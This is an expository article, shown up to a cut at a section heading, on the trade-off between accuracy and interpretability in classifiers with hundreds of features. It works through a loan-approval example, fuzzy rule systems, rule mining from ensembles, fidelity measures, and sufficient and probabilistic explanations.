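# Accuracy and interpretability in classifiers with hundreds of features

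## Classifiers, features and kinds of explanation

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and a credit model sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. A classifier's features are the measured inputs it uses, such as an applicant's income or whether a message contains a certain word. Usually a training procedure fits the classifier to past cases with known outcomes, and the result may be a short formula or a network with millions of parameters.

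People who use a classifier, or are affected by its decisions, often want to know why it produced a particular output. Sometimes they can find out by reading the model. If they cannot follow its workings, the model is a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. High-dimensional classifiers (those with many features, usually a hundred or more) can become too complicated even when each part is simple.

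### A loan decision with three features, then with 300

Suppose a bank decides on small loans from three features: monthly income, the share of that income that goes to existing debts, and the number of late payments in the past two years. It could write its classifier as a rule:

*Approve if income is at least €3,000, debts take less than 40% of it, and the applicant has paid late at most once. Otherwise refuse.*

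It could also use a weighted sum, with a cut-off:

*Score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 0.1 × debt share in percent − 1.5 × late payments. Approve if the score is at least 3.*

An applicant, Ana, earns €4,000, spends 30% of it on debts and has paid late once. Her score is 8 − 3 − 1.5 = 3.5, and the bank approves. With a second late payment she would score 2, and the bank would refuse.

The bank could instead use a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions. The top question is whether the applicant has paid late more than once. For applicants who haven't, the next question is whether debts take less than 40% of their income. For those who have, it is whether their income is at least €6,000. In both cases, the bank approves the application if the answer to the second question is yes and refuses it if the answer is no.

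These classifiers differ slightly, because a high income can make up for late payments in the sum and in the tree, but never in the rule. Each fits in a few lines, and anyone can apply it by hand.

Three hundred features is a realistic number in lending. The test models in FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) ranged from a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) with more than forty features to a neural network with several hundred. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests new financial technology, reports that the most complicated credit models use hundreds or thousands. Suppose, then, that the bank adds 297 features, such as monthly balances and the age of each account, to its original three.

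The rule breaks first. A single rule with 300 conditions would fill several pages, and it would also be useless, because hardly anyone would satisfy it. If 99% of applicants met each condition, independently of the others, only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, would meet them all. In practice the bank would need many shorter rules, each for some combination of circumstances, and combinations multiply much faster than features do. (Putting words like "high" and "low" in place of the numbers, as fuzzy rules do, does not remove the problem.)

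The weighted sum grows more slowly, to a table of 300 weights. Scoring Ana now takes 300 multiplications. At ten seconds each, these take fifty minutes, not including the time to add up the results.

The tree is unusual because it can be hard to read as a whole even when each decision is easy to follow. To use all 300 features, it needs at least 300 questions, and a tree with 300 questions has 301 end points, too many to take in at a glance. But if the tree is well balanced, each applicant passes through only eight or nine questions, so Ana's route to a decision would fit in a short paragraph. A lopsided tree can have much longer paths.

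### Three senses of transparency

Which of these enlarged models a person can still understand depends on what "understand" means. Most of the literature uses the distinctions in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which separates three senses in which a model can be transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person can consider the whole model at once and, given the inputs, work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will reach a unique solution.

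The 300-term weighted sum is decomposable. An inspector can find the line for late payments and see that each one subtracts 1.5 points without reading the other 299 lines. The sum also does well on algorithmic transparency because, as Lipton notes, training a linear model can be proved to converge to a unique solution. It fails on simulatability. A patient clerk with a calculator can reach the right answer in under an hour, and Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but doing the arithmetic is not the same as contemplating the whole model. The clerk would still struggle to predict how the score changes if a dozen features change together.

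Even the decomposability of a linear model is open to some doubt. Decomposability requires features that are individually meaningful, which excludes anonymous or heavily processed inputs, and FinRegLab reports that some of the most complex credit models use "latent" features that the algorithm itself generates. A feature's weight can also change depending on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Each weight in a sum with 300 terms therefore describes the effect of its feature given the other 299, and a reader who looks at one weight alone can misread it.

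Lipton observed that the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of the path from top to bottom, and suggested two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. Our 300-question tree is too large to meet the first, but if it is balanced, it meets the second because each prediction follows only a short path.

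Lipton concluded that no family of models is intrinsically interpretable, including linear models, rule systems and trees, and that a large enough model from any of these families could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later surveys kept his three senses of transparency. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat simulatability as the most demanding, so a simulatable model also satisfies the other two. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives a very large set of simple rules as an example of a model that is simple but not simulatable. The benchmark study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these three senses, and caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable, since a tree can be too deep to simulate.

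### Explaining one decision, explaining the model

The path through the tree is a local explanation, which explains a single prediction, while the full chart is a global explanation, which describes the behaviour of the entire model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) organises explanation methods by this distinction and by where the explanation comes from.

An inherently interpretable model serves as its own explanation. The bank can explain its three-feature rule, for example, by printing it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. One common kind is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box, either everywhere or only near one case. Another is feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. A third is a counterfactual, which describes a small change that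 would have altered the outcome.

The two distinctions are independent. After her second late payment, for example, Ana's score is 2. Income contributes +8, debts −3 and late payments −3, which is a feature attribution that anyone can read from the formula. With one fewer late payment, she would have scored 3.5 and been approved, which is a counterfactual. Both explanations are local. With a neural network, nobody can read such explanations from the formula, so a post-hoc method has to estimate or search for them.

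The 300-term sum is harder to place. Its structure is visible, so in one sense it needs no separate explanation. But Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a model "interpretable" only if its logic is explicit by design and its complexity is human-scale, and the sum doesn't meet that definition. The bank would probably end up summarising it after the fact, much as it would a neural network.

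Writers use the terms "explainable" and "interpretable" in different ways. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) call a model explainable if a human can learn why it produced an output and interpretable if a human can understand its inner workings. They note that other bodies reverse these definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues report no consensus on what counts as an explanation. They found a formal definition of the goal in only 11% of 617 papers on the subject from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024.

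Post-hoc methods are attractive because the bank can keep whatever model predicts best and explain it afterwards. How much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model instead is disputed. Post-hoc explanations may be plausible but misleading, as Lipton already stressed, so the bank needs ways to check them.

### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the outputs of the model it describes. For a surrogate *g* of a black box *f*, the simplest measure is the share of cases on which the two agree:

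$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bank's 300-feature model is a black box, and an analyst proposes a one-line surrogate for it: approve if debts take less than 40% of income. On 100 past applicants the two compare as follows.

| | Surrogate: approve | Surrogate: refuse |
|---|---|---|
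| Black box: approve | 66 | 4 |
| Black box: refuse | 6 | 24 |

The surrogate and the black box agree on 66 + 24 = 90 applicants, so fidelity is 90%, although a surrogate that approved everybody would score 70%. Agreement is lower among the 30 people whom the black box refused, at 24 out of 30, or 80%. The surrogate approves the other six, so it cannot explain why they were refused. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, call this concern homogeneity, meaning that a property such as fidelity should hold equally across groups.

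Fidelity also differs from accuracy. If the black box predicts repayment correctly for 85 of the 100 applicants, the surrogate could be right for anywhere between 75 and 95 of them, depending on which model is right in the ten cases where they differ. The two models can also agree on outputs for different reasons. The black box might rely on postcodes that happen to track debt, and the surrogate would match it just as well. Subhash and colleagues describe fidelity in general as capturing the model's true decision process, but the formulas they collect for explanations that make their own predictions measure how closely the outputs match. This difference matters most to someone checking whether the black box uses a forbidden feature.

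An explanation is stable if it stays the same when the data or the training run changes slightly. If the analyst drew another 100 applicants and the best one-line surrogate used late payments instead of debts, at the same 90% fidelity, the explanation would be unstable, and Ana could hear a different reason depending on the week she asked. Researchers also measure how much the explanation of one case can change when that case's inputs change slightly. Subhash and colleagues call this narrower version of stability "robustness", but they warn that authors use these terms loosely, and that what some call robustness others call stability or even fidelity.

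In practice, many people do not check the quality of explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues ran a small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either did not evaluate whether explanations were faithful or assumed they were.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

When a bank refuses Ana, she wants to know why and what to change. Miller's (2018) review of research on how people explain things to one another, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two selected causes, rarely the complete cause. So 300 features need not be a problem for Ana, as long as the one or two she hears about are the right ones. Subhash and colleagues make this condition precise by saying that the output should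 change if she acts on the listed features.

A caseworker, such as the bank's loan officer, has to judge whether a recommendation is justified before acting on it. Arya and colleagues suggest showing similar past applicants and their outcomes to help with this. This is also a local explanation, but it is meant for a reader who has some expertise and many other case files.

An auditor or regulator needs the global view, because they must judge whether the whole system complies with the law. Explaining a thousand individual decisions would not settle that. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), auditors and regulators need a degree of formality and accountability that may conflict with the simplicity end users want. Adding features therefore probably hurts the auditor more than it hurts Ana, because her explanation can stay short while the auditor has to examine the whole table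 of weights.

Developers want explanations that help them find faults and improve the model, and they may be the main audience in practice. One Dutch bank in the interview study *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) regarded its model developers as the most important users of explanations for its consumer-credit system. According to the same study, most refusals of consumer loans in the Netherlands follow from simple lending standards that cap the loan according to the applicant's finances, so those standards explain the refusal. The AI model most needs explaining in edge cases, where it departs from the bank's traditional model.

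Three questions remain open for the cases that do depend on the 300 features. The first is why explanations that work for three features fail for 300. The second is whether the usual remedies work. The bank can build a small model from the start, extract rules from a black box or merge its features into a few named groups. The third is what the people who oversee the decisions can check when these remedies work only in part.

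## How rules in words grow with the number of features

The bank's three-feature rule can approve an applicant who earns €3,000 but must refuse one who earns €2,999. A loan officer would more naturally talk about "high" and "low" incomes, with no exact border between them. Fuzzy classifiers use if-then rules made of such words, so we can use them to test whether plain wording is enough to keep a model with 300 features understandable.

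In *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, Zadeh (1973) argued that as a system becomes more complex, people become less able to describe it in ways that are both precise and significant. Beyond some threshold, the two qualities become "almost mutually exclusive". He called this the principle of incompatibility. He was thinking of economies, cities and other systems centred on people, and he stated the principle informally, without a proof or a way to measure either quality. He supported it by observing that people cope with large amounts of information by summarising it, keeping only what the task requires, and that a summary is always approximate. He therefore proposed describing complex systems in approximate words.

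### From words to a decision

A computer can apply a linguistic term such as "high" only if someone defines it. Zadeh defined such terms with fuzzy sets, to which a thing can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. In his example, 5 and 6 fully count as "several", 4 and 7 count to degree 0.8, and 3 and 8 to degree 0.5. A membership function gives the degree for each value.

Suppose the bank decides that an income is "high" to degree 0 up to €2,500 and to degree 1 from €5,000, with a straight line in between. Ana's €4,000 is then high to degree 0.6, and if "low" is the opposite of "high", it is also low to degree 0.4. Similar definitions might make her debts "low" to degree 0.75 and her late payments "few" to degree 0.8. One of the bank's rules could be:

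*If income is high and debts are low and late payments are few, approve.*

The classifier measures how well Ana fits this rule by multiplying the three memberships: 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.36. This product is the rule's firing strength. A second rule, for refusing people with a low income, low debts and few late payments, has a firing strength of 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the classifier uses the rule with the highest firing strength, Ana gets her loan.

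Rules that end in a class read almost like ordinary sentences. But the most widely used fuzzy classifiers follow the Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) design, named after the three researchers who developed it, in which each rule ends in a set of formulas. With *D* features and *C* classes, rule *k* has the form

$$\text{IF } x_1 \text{ is } A_{k,1} \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } x_D \text{ is } A_{k,D} \text{ THEN } y_k^c = b_{k,0}^c + \sum_{d=1}^{D} b_{k,d}^c\, x_d \quad \text{for } c = 1, \dots, C$$

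Here $A_{k,d}$ is the term that rule *k* applies to feature *d*, and the rule computes one weighted sum for each class. The classifier then averages the rules' results, giving more weight to rules that fire strongly, and chooses the class with the highest average:

$$y^c = \frac{\sum_k f_k\, y_k^c}{\sum_k f_k}, \qquad f_k = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \mu_{k,d}(x_d)$$

where $\mu_{k,d}$ is the membership function of $A_{k,d}$ and $f_k$ is the firing strength.

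With two classes, the bank needs only one formula per rule and approves whenever the weighted average of the results is positive. Suppose the first rule's formula is 1 + 0.75 × income in thousands − 0.02 × debt share in percent − 0.4 × late payments. For Ana it gives 1 + 3 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 3. If the second rule's formula gives −1, the average is (0.36 × 3 − 0.24 × 1) / 0.60 = 1.4, and the bank approves.

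A TSK rule contains a complete weighted sum, and the words only determine how much that sum counts. According to *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026), TSK systems tuned only for accuracy come to resemble black boxes.

### More rules, or longer ones

The most thorough way to write fuzzy rules is to write one for every combination of terms. With three terms per feature, such as "low", "medium" and "high", two features need 3² = 9 rules. Ten features need 59,049, and twenty need about 3.5 billion. With 300 features, the number of rules has 144 digits.

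Developers avoid this by grouping similar training cases into clusters and writing one rule per cluster. The number of rules then depends on the number of clusters, not the number of features. But Xue, Chang and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy System with Integrated Feature Selection and Rule Extraction* that each rule still has one condition for every feature. Thirty such rules on 300 features contain 9,000 conditions. Zadeh's summaries were short because they left out whatever the task did not need. Replacing €4,000 with "fairly high" makes one measurement less precise but leaves the other 299 in the rule.

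Longer rules are not necessarily more accurate. Elkano, Bustince and Galar (2019), in *Do we still need fuzzy classifiers for Small Data*, compared several fuzzy classifiers on 18 datasets with 3 to 33 features. A method that puts every feature into every rule produced 931 rules on average, with 13.6 conditions each, and classified 74.8% of cases correctly. Another method, which searches for short combinations that occur often, produced 25 rules of two conditions and reached 82.7%. On one dataset with 14 features, the first method produced 13,225 rules and the second about 15. The methods differed in more than rule length, since the second also used five terms per feature instead of three and fitted them to the data. The long rules were more accurate on two of the 18 datasets, in one case by nine percentage points.

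Multiplying memberships can also drive a rule's firing strength toward zero as conditions are added. If a case satisfies each of 100 conditions to degree 0.9, the rule's firing strength is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, even though the case fits every condition well. With 7,129 conditions, the most that Xue and colleagues faced, the product is about 10⁻³²⁶, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. When they tried multiplication on seven datasets with more than 1,000 features, it failed on all of them. Their system instead uses an approximate minimum, so a rule's firing strength is close to its lowest membership.

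Small firing strengths are a problem because they shrink at different rates as features are added. The averaging step divides by their total, which would cancel the shrinkage only if it were uniform. Suppose a case fits one rule to degree 0.9 on every feature and another to degree 0.85. With three features, the first rule gets 54% of the weight. With 100 features it gets 99.7%, although the case fits both rules almost equally well. Cui, Wu and Xu (2021), in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, traced the poor performance of TSK classifiers on many features to this kind of saturation, and tested two ways of combining rules that avoid it. Such methods help the classifier learn, but they don't shorten its rules.

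The formulas in each rule also grow with the number of features. The ISOLET speech dataset has 617 features and 26 classes, one for each spoken letter of the alphabet. In a TSK classifier, each rule has one formula per class, and each formula has 617 weights and a constant. A classifier with 30 rules therefore has 30 × 26 × 618 = 482,040 coefficients, about 62 for every recording in the dataset. High-dimensional data typically require more than 30 rules, according to *A Self-Constructing Multi-Expert Fuzzy System for High-dimensional Data Classification* (Ren, Chang and colleagues, 2024).

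### Mining short rules from an ensemble

Ren and colleagues write that, with hundreds of features, a fuzzy classifier's explanations include so many of them that decision-makers struggle to find the key factors. They consider this a major reason why TSK classifiers lose their transparency. They did not test the claim on decision-makers, but it is hard to doubt when one rule has 617 conditions, far more than anyone can hold in working memory.

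Their remedy starts with an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote. Each member is a TSK classifier trained on its own random sample of the cases. It begins with a few rules based on clusters and adds more during training, up to 30. For each case, a member drops the rules that fire less strongly than its average, and the rest vote. Members that did well on cases outside their own sample have more influence.

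Ren and colleagues next search all these rules for patterns using FP-Growth, an algorithm for finding items that often occur together, such as products in shopping baskets. Here each rule is a basket and each condition, such as "x3 is high", is an item. They call short combinations that recur across many members "stable rules". Others had already mined ensembles of decision trees in this way. Finally, Ren and colleagues rank the stable rules by how strongly each one fires.

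To explain a single case, the method mines only the members that classified it correctly, and only the rules that fired and gave the correct class. This keeps out noise, but it requires knowing the correct class. The bank does not know whether Ana will repay when it decides on her loan. An auditor looking for the cause of a wrong refusal would have a similar problem, because the search discards the rules that produced the refusal.

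The ensemble itself is accurate. Ren and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets against six other classifiers, including a random forest (a large ensemble of decision trees), a fuzzy neural network called RFNN, and a single decision tree. The table gives the percentage of cases each classified correctly.

| Dataset | Features | Ren and colleagues' ensemble | Random forest | RFNN | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
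| Parkinson's disease | 754 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 79.8 |
| Gas sensors | 128 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 85.6 |
| Musk | 166 | 99.4 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 95.6 |
| ISOLET | 617 | 93.8 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 52.1 |
| Secom | 591 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 91.1 |
| Human activity | 561 | 89.2 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 76.2 |
| Spambase | 57 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| Mouse proteins | 80 | 98.7 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 79.3 |
| Kitchen reviews | 300 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 52.6 |
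| Book reviews | 300 | 66.3 | 61.8 | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Film reviews | 300 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 63.6 |
| Music reviews | 300 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 59.7 |

The ensemble came first on six datasets, the random forest on four and RFNN on two. The differences among these three were not statistically significant, but the ensemble was significantly better than the other four classifiers. When Ren and colleagues added random noise to the data, their ensemble did best on 11 of the 12 datasets. On ISOLET it still reached 85.2%, while the random forest fell to 55.1%.

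All these figures describe the full ensemble, which has hundreds of long rules. The set of stable rules is much smaller. Ren and colleagues show some of them for the Musk data, where the task is to recognise musk molecules from 166 measurements. For one positive case, an ensemble of 30 members yielded four rules, and every condition in them requires a feature to be "extremely low".

| Mined rule | Features that are extremely low | Firing strength |
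|---|---|---|
| 1 | x11, x17, x78, x133 | 0.138 |
| 2 | x17, x18, x78, x133 | 0.227 |
| 3 | x17, x18, x78 | 0.189 |
| 4 | x11, x17, x18, x133 | 0.155 |

Three or four conditions are easier to read than 166, but a chemist would first have to look up what x17 measures. For a negative case, the method also found four rules, but two of them had firing strengths below 0.001. The ranking step is therefore necessary, because a pattern can be common in the ensemble and still barely apply to the case being explained.

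In the table, rule 2 fires more strongly than rule 3, which is puzzling because rule 2 has all the conditions of rule 3 and one more. A membership is never above 1, so an extra condition can't raise a product of memberships. Ren and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps different members of the ensemble define "extremely low" differently, in which case two rules with the same wording may not mean the same thing.

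They also illustrate the method with a made-up example of three rules on 11 features, and here the text and the table disagree. The stable rule in the text is that x3 is high, x5 is high and x9 is low. The relevant rows of their table are:

| Feature | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | high | high | high |
| x5 | high | medium | very low |
| x6 | very high | very high | very high |
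| x9 | medium | low | low |
| x10 | low | low | low |

The three rules agree on x3, x6 and x10, so the stable rule should use those. The error is probably a slip, but it is easy to miss because the wrong rule sounds as plausible as the right one.

More seriously, Ren and colleagues report no fidelity score for the mined rules, so the ensemble's 99.4% accuracy is not evidence that the four rules describe how it works. They also didn't test whether the rules help people make better decisions or find the key factors faster.

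### Keeping the rules few and short

Other researchers limit the rules before training, so that the short rules are the classifier and no fidelity problem arises. Ajimoto, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on Multi-Class Online Fuzzy Classifiers for Dynamic Environments*, allow each rule at most two conditions and mark every other feature "Don't Care". With *m* terms and *n* features, the number of possible rules is then

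$$m^2 \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2} + m\,n + 1$$

which counts the rules with two conditions, one condition and none. For three terms per feature, this makes an enormous difference:

| Features | All combinations | At most two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 436 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 1,771 |
| 300 | about 10¹⁴³ | 404,551 |

Each rule is now easy to read, but 300 features still produce over 400,000 rules, and all of them contribute to the decision. Ajimoto and colleagues suggest reading only the rules with the largest weights. On a dataset of iris flowers with four features, the top rule for one species was that petal length and petal width are both medium, which fitted the data well. They tested no dataset with more than 13 features, so they did not find out how much the top few rules would leave out when thousands of others also affect the decision.

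Limiting the number of rules as well produces a classifier that a person can read in full. The method in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) lets the user set both limits. One of the paper's classifiers predicts diabetes from eight features with six rules. Five identify people without diabetes, for example by a low body mass index, and the sixth predicts diabetes when glucose is high. A doctor could read all six in a minute and object to any that look wrong.

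Across 40 datasets with 2 to 85 features, this method averaged about 14 rules of two conditions and classified 76.9% of cases correctly. A random forest reached 85.9%. The most accurate classifier that the study counted as interpretable reached 82.3%, but it used about 100 rules with more than eight conditions each.

Most of the accuracy lost by Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues' classifier probably comes from having so few short rules, or from the difficulty of finding good ones. They think the three-word vocabulary held it back, but a neural network they trained only on the degrees to which each feature was low, medium or high reached 83.3% accuracy, while one trained on the original numbers reached 82.8%. Converting the numbers to words therefore lost almost no information that the network could use.

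In a later paper, *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, the same three researchers, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), describe a rule base with hundreds of rules as essentially a black box. Their own fuzzy trees average about 10 rules, with 2.3 conditions each. On ten datasets with at most 57 features, these trees classified 76.9% of cases correctly, compared with 81.8% and 83.6% for two standard decision-tree methods. The paper reports averages of about 40 and 132 rules for those two methods, but these figures match the averages in the earlier 40-dataset study to the second decimal. They probably don't describe the same ten datasets, so the true difference in size is uncertain.

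Adjusting the definitions of "low", "medium" and "high" to the data raised the fuzzy trees' accuracy to 79.7%. The trees keep the three terms in order during this adjustment, but in other systems, training can move the membership functions until "medium" and "high" cover almost the same values. Readers then learn little from a rule, even a short one. Khaled and colleagues distinguish structural interpretability, which is the size of a rule base, from semantic interpretability, which is the clarity of its terms. Their method follows each training step for accuracy with a step that restores the distance between neighbouring terms. It kept the terms distinct with competitive accuracy on nine datasets, though the task was to predict numbers, not classes.

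None of these compact methods was tried on more than 85 features. Xue and colleagues used datasets with thousands, and their system discards features before building its final rules. On leukaemia data from 72 patients, it reduced 7,129 features to about 12 and used about four rules. Its accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 80.0% for a version that kept every feature. Discarding features raised accuracy on four of the seven large datasets and lowered it on the other three. The largest drop, from 97.5% to 77.7%, was on a dataset with ten classes, where the system kept 45 of 2,400 features and 76 rules. Those rules still contain about 35,000 coefficients.

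A short list of fuzzy rules can be more complicated than it looks, because several rules can apply to the same case. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, measured this by converting fuzzy rules into crisp ones (rules with exact borders) that make identical decisions. In their small example, a low first feature points to one class and a high second feature to another. A case can satisfy both rules to some degree, so the crisp version needs extra rules to choose between the classes, such as "the first feature is more low than the second is high". In the worst case, every possible group of rules overlaps somewhere, and each rule in the group needs its own crisp rule for the cases it matches most strongly. *N* fuzzy rules can therefore require up to *N* × 2^(*N*−1) crisp ones.

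On a dataset of vehicles with 18 features, eight fuzzy rules became 686 crisp rules. When each crisp rule could use only one range per feature, the number rose to 104,102. The eight fuzzy rules were right only 44% of the time, while an ordinary rule learner reached 68% with 16 rules. But the number of fuzzy rules poorly predicts the number of crisp rules. On credit data with 14 features, five fuzzy rules became 63 crisp rules, while seven became only 45. Another version, with three fuzzy rules, became four crisp rules and classified 86% of test cases correctly, as many as any method in the comparison.

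## How many features a correct explanation has to name

Fuzzy rules describe a whole classifier, but Ana only wants to know why the bank decided as it did in her case. A few of the 300 features might be enough to explain that. The number needed depends on what we require of them. A strict requirement is that the named features settle the decision by themselves, so that different values for the other features could not have changed it.

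### Sufficient reasons

Let *f* be a classifier and *v* a case with feature values $v_1, \dots, v_n$. A set *S* of features guarantees the decision if every possible case *z* with the same values on *S* gets the same class:

$$\text{for every } z: \quad \big(z_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(v)$$

The full set of features always gives this guarantee, so the definition also requires that removing any one feature from *S* would break it. A set that meets both conditions is a sufficient reason. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls it an abductive explanation, as does much of the literature.

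Under the bank's three-feature rule, the sufficient reason for Ana's approval contains all three features, because a bad enough value of any one would lead to a refusal. After her second late payment, the bank refuses her, and the late payments alone are a sufficient reason. If the rule had 300 conditions, the explanation of an approval would have to name all 300 features, but one feature might still be enough to explain a refusal.

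These reasons refer to exact values, such as an income of €4,000. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a version that widens each value to a range, as far as it can while the guarantee still holds. Ana's income condition would then read "at least €3,000", which is more useful to her.

The usual way to find a sufficient reason is deletion:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the case.
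2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value. If the decision can now change, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
3. Repeat until every feature has had a turn. The features that are still fixed form a sufficient reason.

The bank's decision tree shows how this works for Ana's original application, which had one late payment. The tree checks late payments first and then either debts or income.

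| Feature freed | Can the decision change? | Features still fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | No, the tree never asks about it after one late payment | Debts, late payments |
| Debts | Yes, at 40% or more | Debts, late payments |
| Late payments | Yes, with two late payments and an income below €6,000 | Debts, late payments |

The method needs to test each feature only once, because freeing more features can never restore a guarantee that has already failed. But the order of testing can change which features remain. If Ana earned €7,000, starting with income would again leave debts and late payments. Starting with late payments would leave income and debts, since her income would get her approved even after a second late payment. Both reasons are correct, and the one she heard would depend on the order the bank happened to use.

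The reasons can also differ in length. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features form a sufficient reason only together, while a third feature is sufficient alone. Deletion can therefore return a reason that is longer than necessary, even though no feature can be removed from it.

The difficulty of each check depends on the model. For a weighted sum, we can give every free feature its most damaging value and compute the total. For a tree, we look for a path that fits the fixed values and ends in another class. A neural network requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region changes the output. Finding the shortest reason can be much harder than finding one by deletion. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) reviews known results showing that finding the shortest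 reason is easy for linear models, NP-hard for decision trees (so no known method is fast in every case) and harder still for neural networks.

### Accepting a small chance of error

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the unnamed features, including combinations that no applicant will ever have. The probabilistic version only asks that the decision stay the same with probability at least δ:

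$$\Pr\big(f(z) = f(v) \;\big|\; z_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\ge\; \delta$$

With δ = 0.95, the bank could tell a refused applicant that 95% of people who share the listed features would also be refused.

Suppose a classifier has 101 yes-or-no features and approves a case if most of them are "yes". All of Ana's features are "yes". An explanation has to name 51 of them to guarantee her approval, because if it named only 50, the other 51 could all be "no".

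Suppose that each unnamed feature is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, independently of the others. If the explanation names 16 features, the remaining 85 will contain 42.5 more "yes" answers on average, for a total of 58.5. The total falls below 51 only about 4% of the time, so 16 features are enough to reach 95%, while 15 fall slightly short.

| Features | Needed for certainty | Needed for 95% |
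|---|---|---|
| 101 | 51 | 16 |
| 301 | 151 | 28 |
| 1,001 | 501 | 51 |
| 10,001 | 5,001 | 164 |

For certainty, the explanation always has to name just over half the features, so its length grows in proportion to their number. The 95% column grows with the square root. If the explanation names *k* of *n* features, the expected number of "yes" answers is *k*/2 above the break-even point of *n*/2. The standard deviation of the unnamed answers is √(*n* − *k*)/2. A normal distribution stays above a point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 95% of the time, so we need

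$$\frac{k}{2} \ge 1.645 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n-k}}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \ge 1.645\sqrt{n-k}$$

An explanation that guarantees the classifier's prediction has to name enough features to outweigh all the unnamed ones, even if they all count against that prediction. A probabilistic explanation can name fewer, because the effects of unnamed features with random values mostly cancel out, and the named features only have to outweigh the remainder.

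The majority vote is a bad case because all its features count equally. Subercaseaux and colleagues consider a weighted sum of 1,000 yes-or-no features, where the first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1, and the cut-off is 1,250. If every feature is "yes", guaranteeing the classification takes 251 features, the heavy one and any 250 others. But the heavy feature alone makes that classification more than 99.9999% likely, because the others contribute about 500 on average and need to contribute only 250. With a cut-off of 1,000, the heavy feature alone would guarantee it. Both kinds of explanation stay short if a few features outweigh all the rest combined, however many features the classifier has.

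Probabilistic reasons are harder to compute, partly because naming another feature can make an explanation worse. In a five-feature example from the same paper, naming the first feature gives a 50% chance of the same decision. Adding the fifth, which counted against the decision, lowers the chance to 37.5%. Deletion can therefore stop too early, at a set that can't lose any single feature but could lose two together. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a minimal probabilistic reason even for a decision tree, although deletion easily finds a minimal reason that guarantees the decision. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast method that works if the user accepts a δ slightly different from the one requested. Like the majority example, it assumes that the unnamed features are independent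 coin flips.

An auditor might want to know which features usually settle decisions across all applicants. For this purpose, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a global version that averages the probability over cases drawn from a chosen distribution. The average can be high even if the listed features settle very little for some group of applicants.

### Measured sizes

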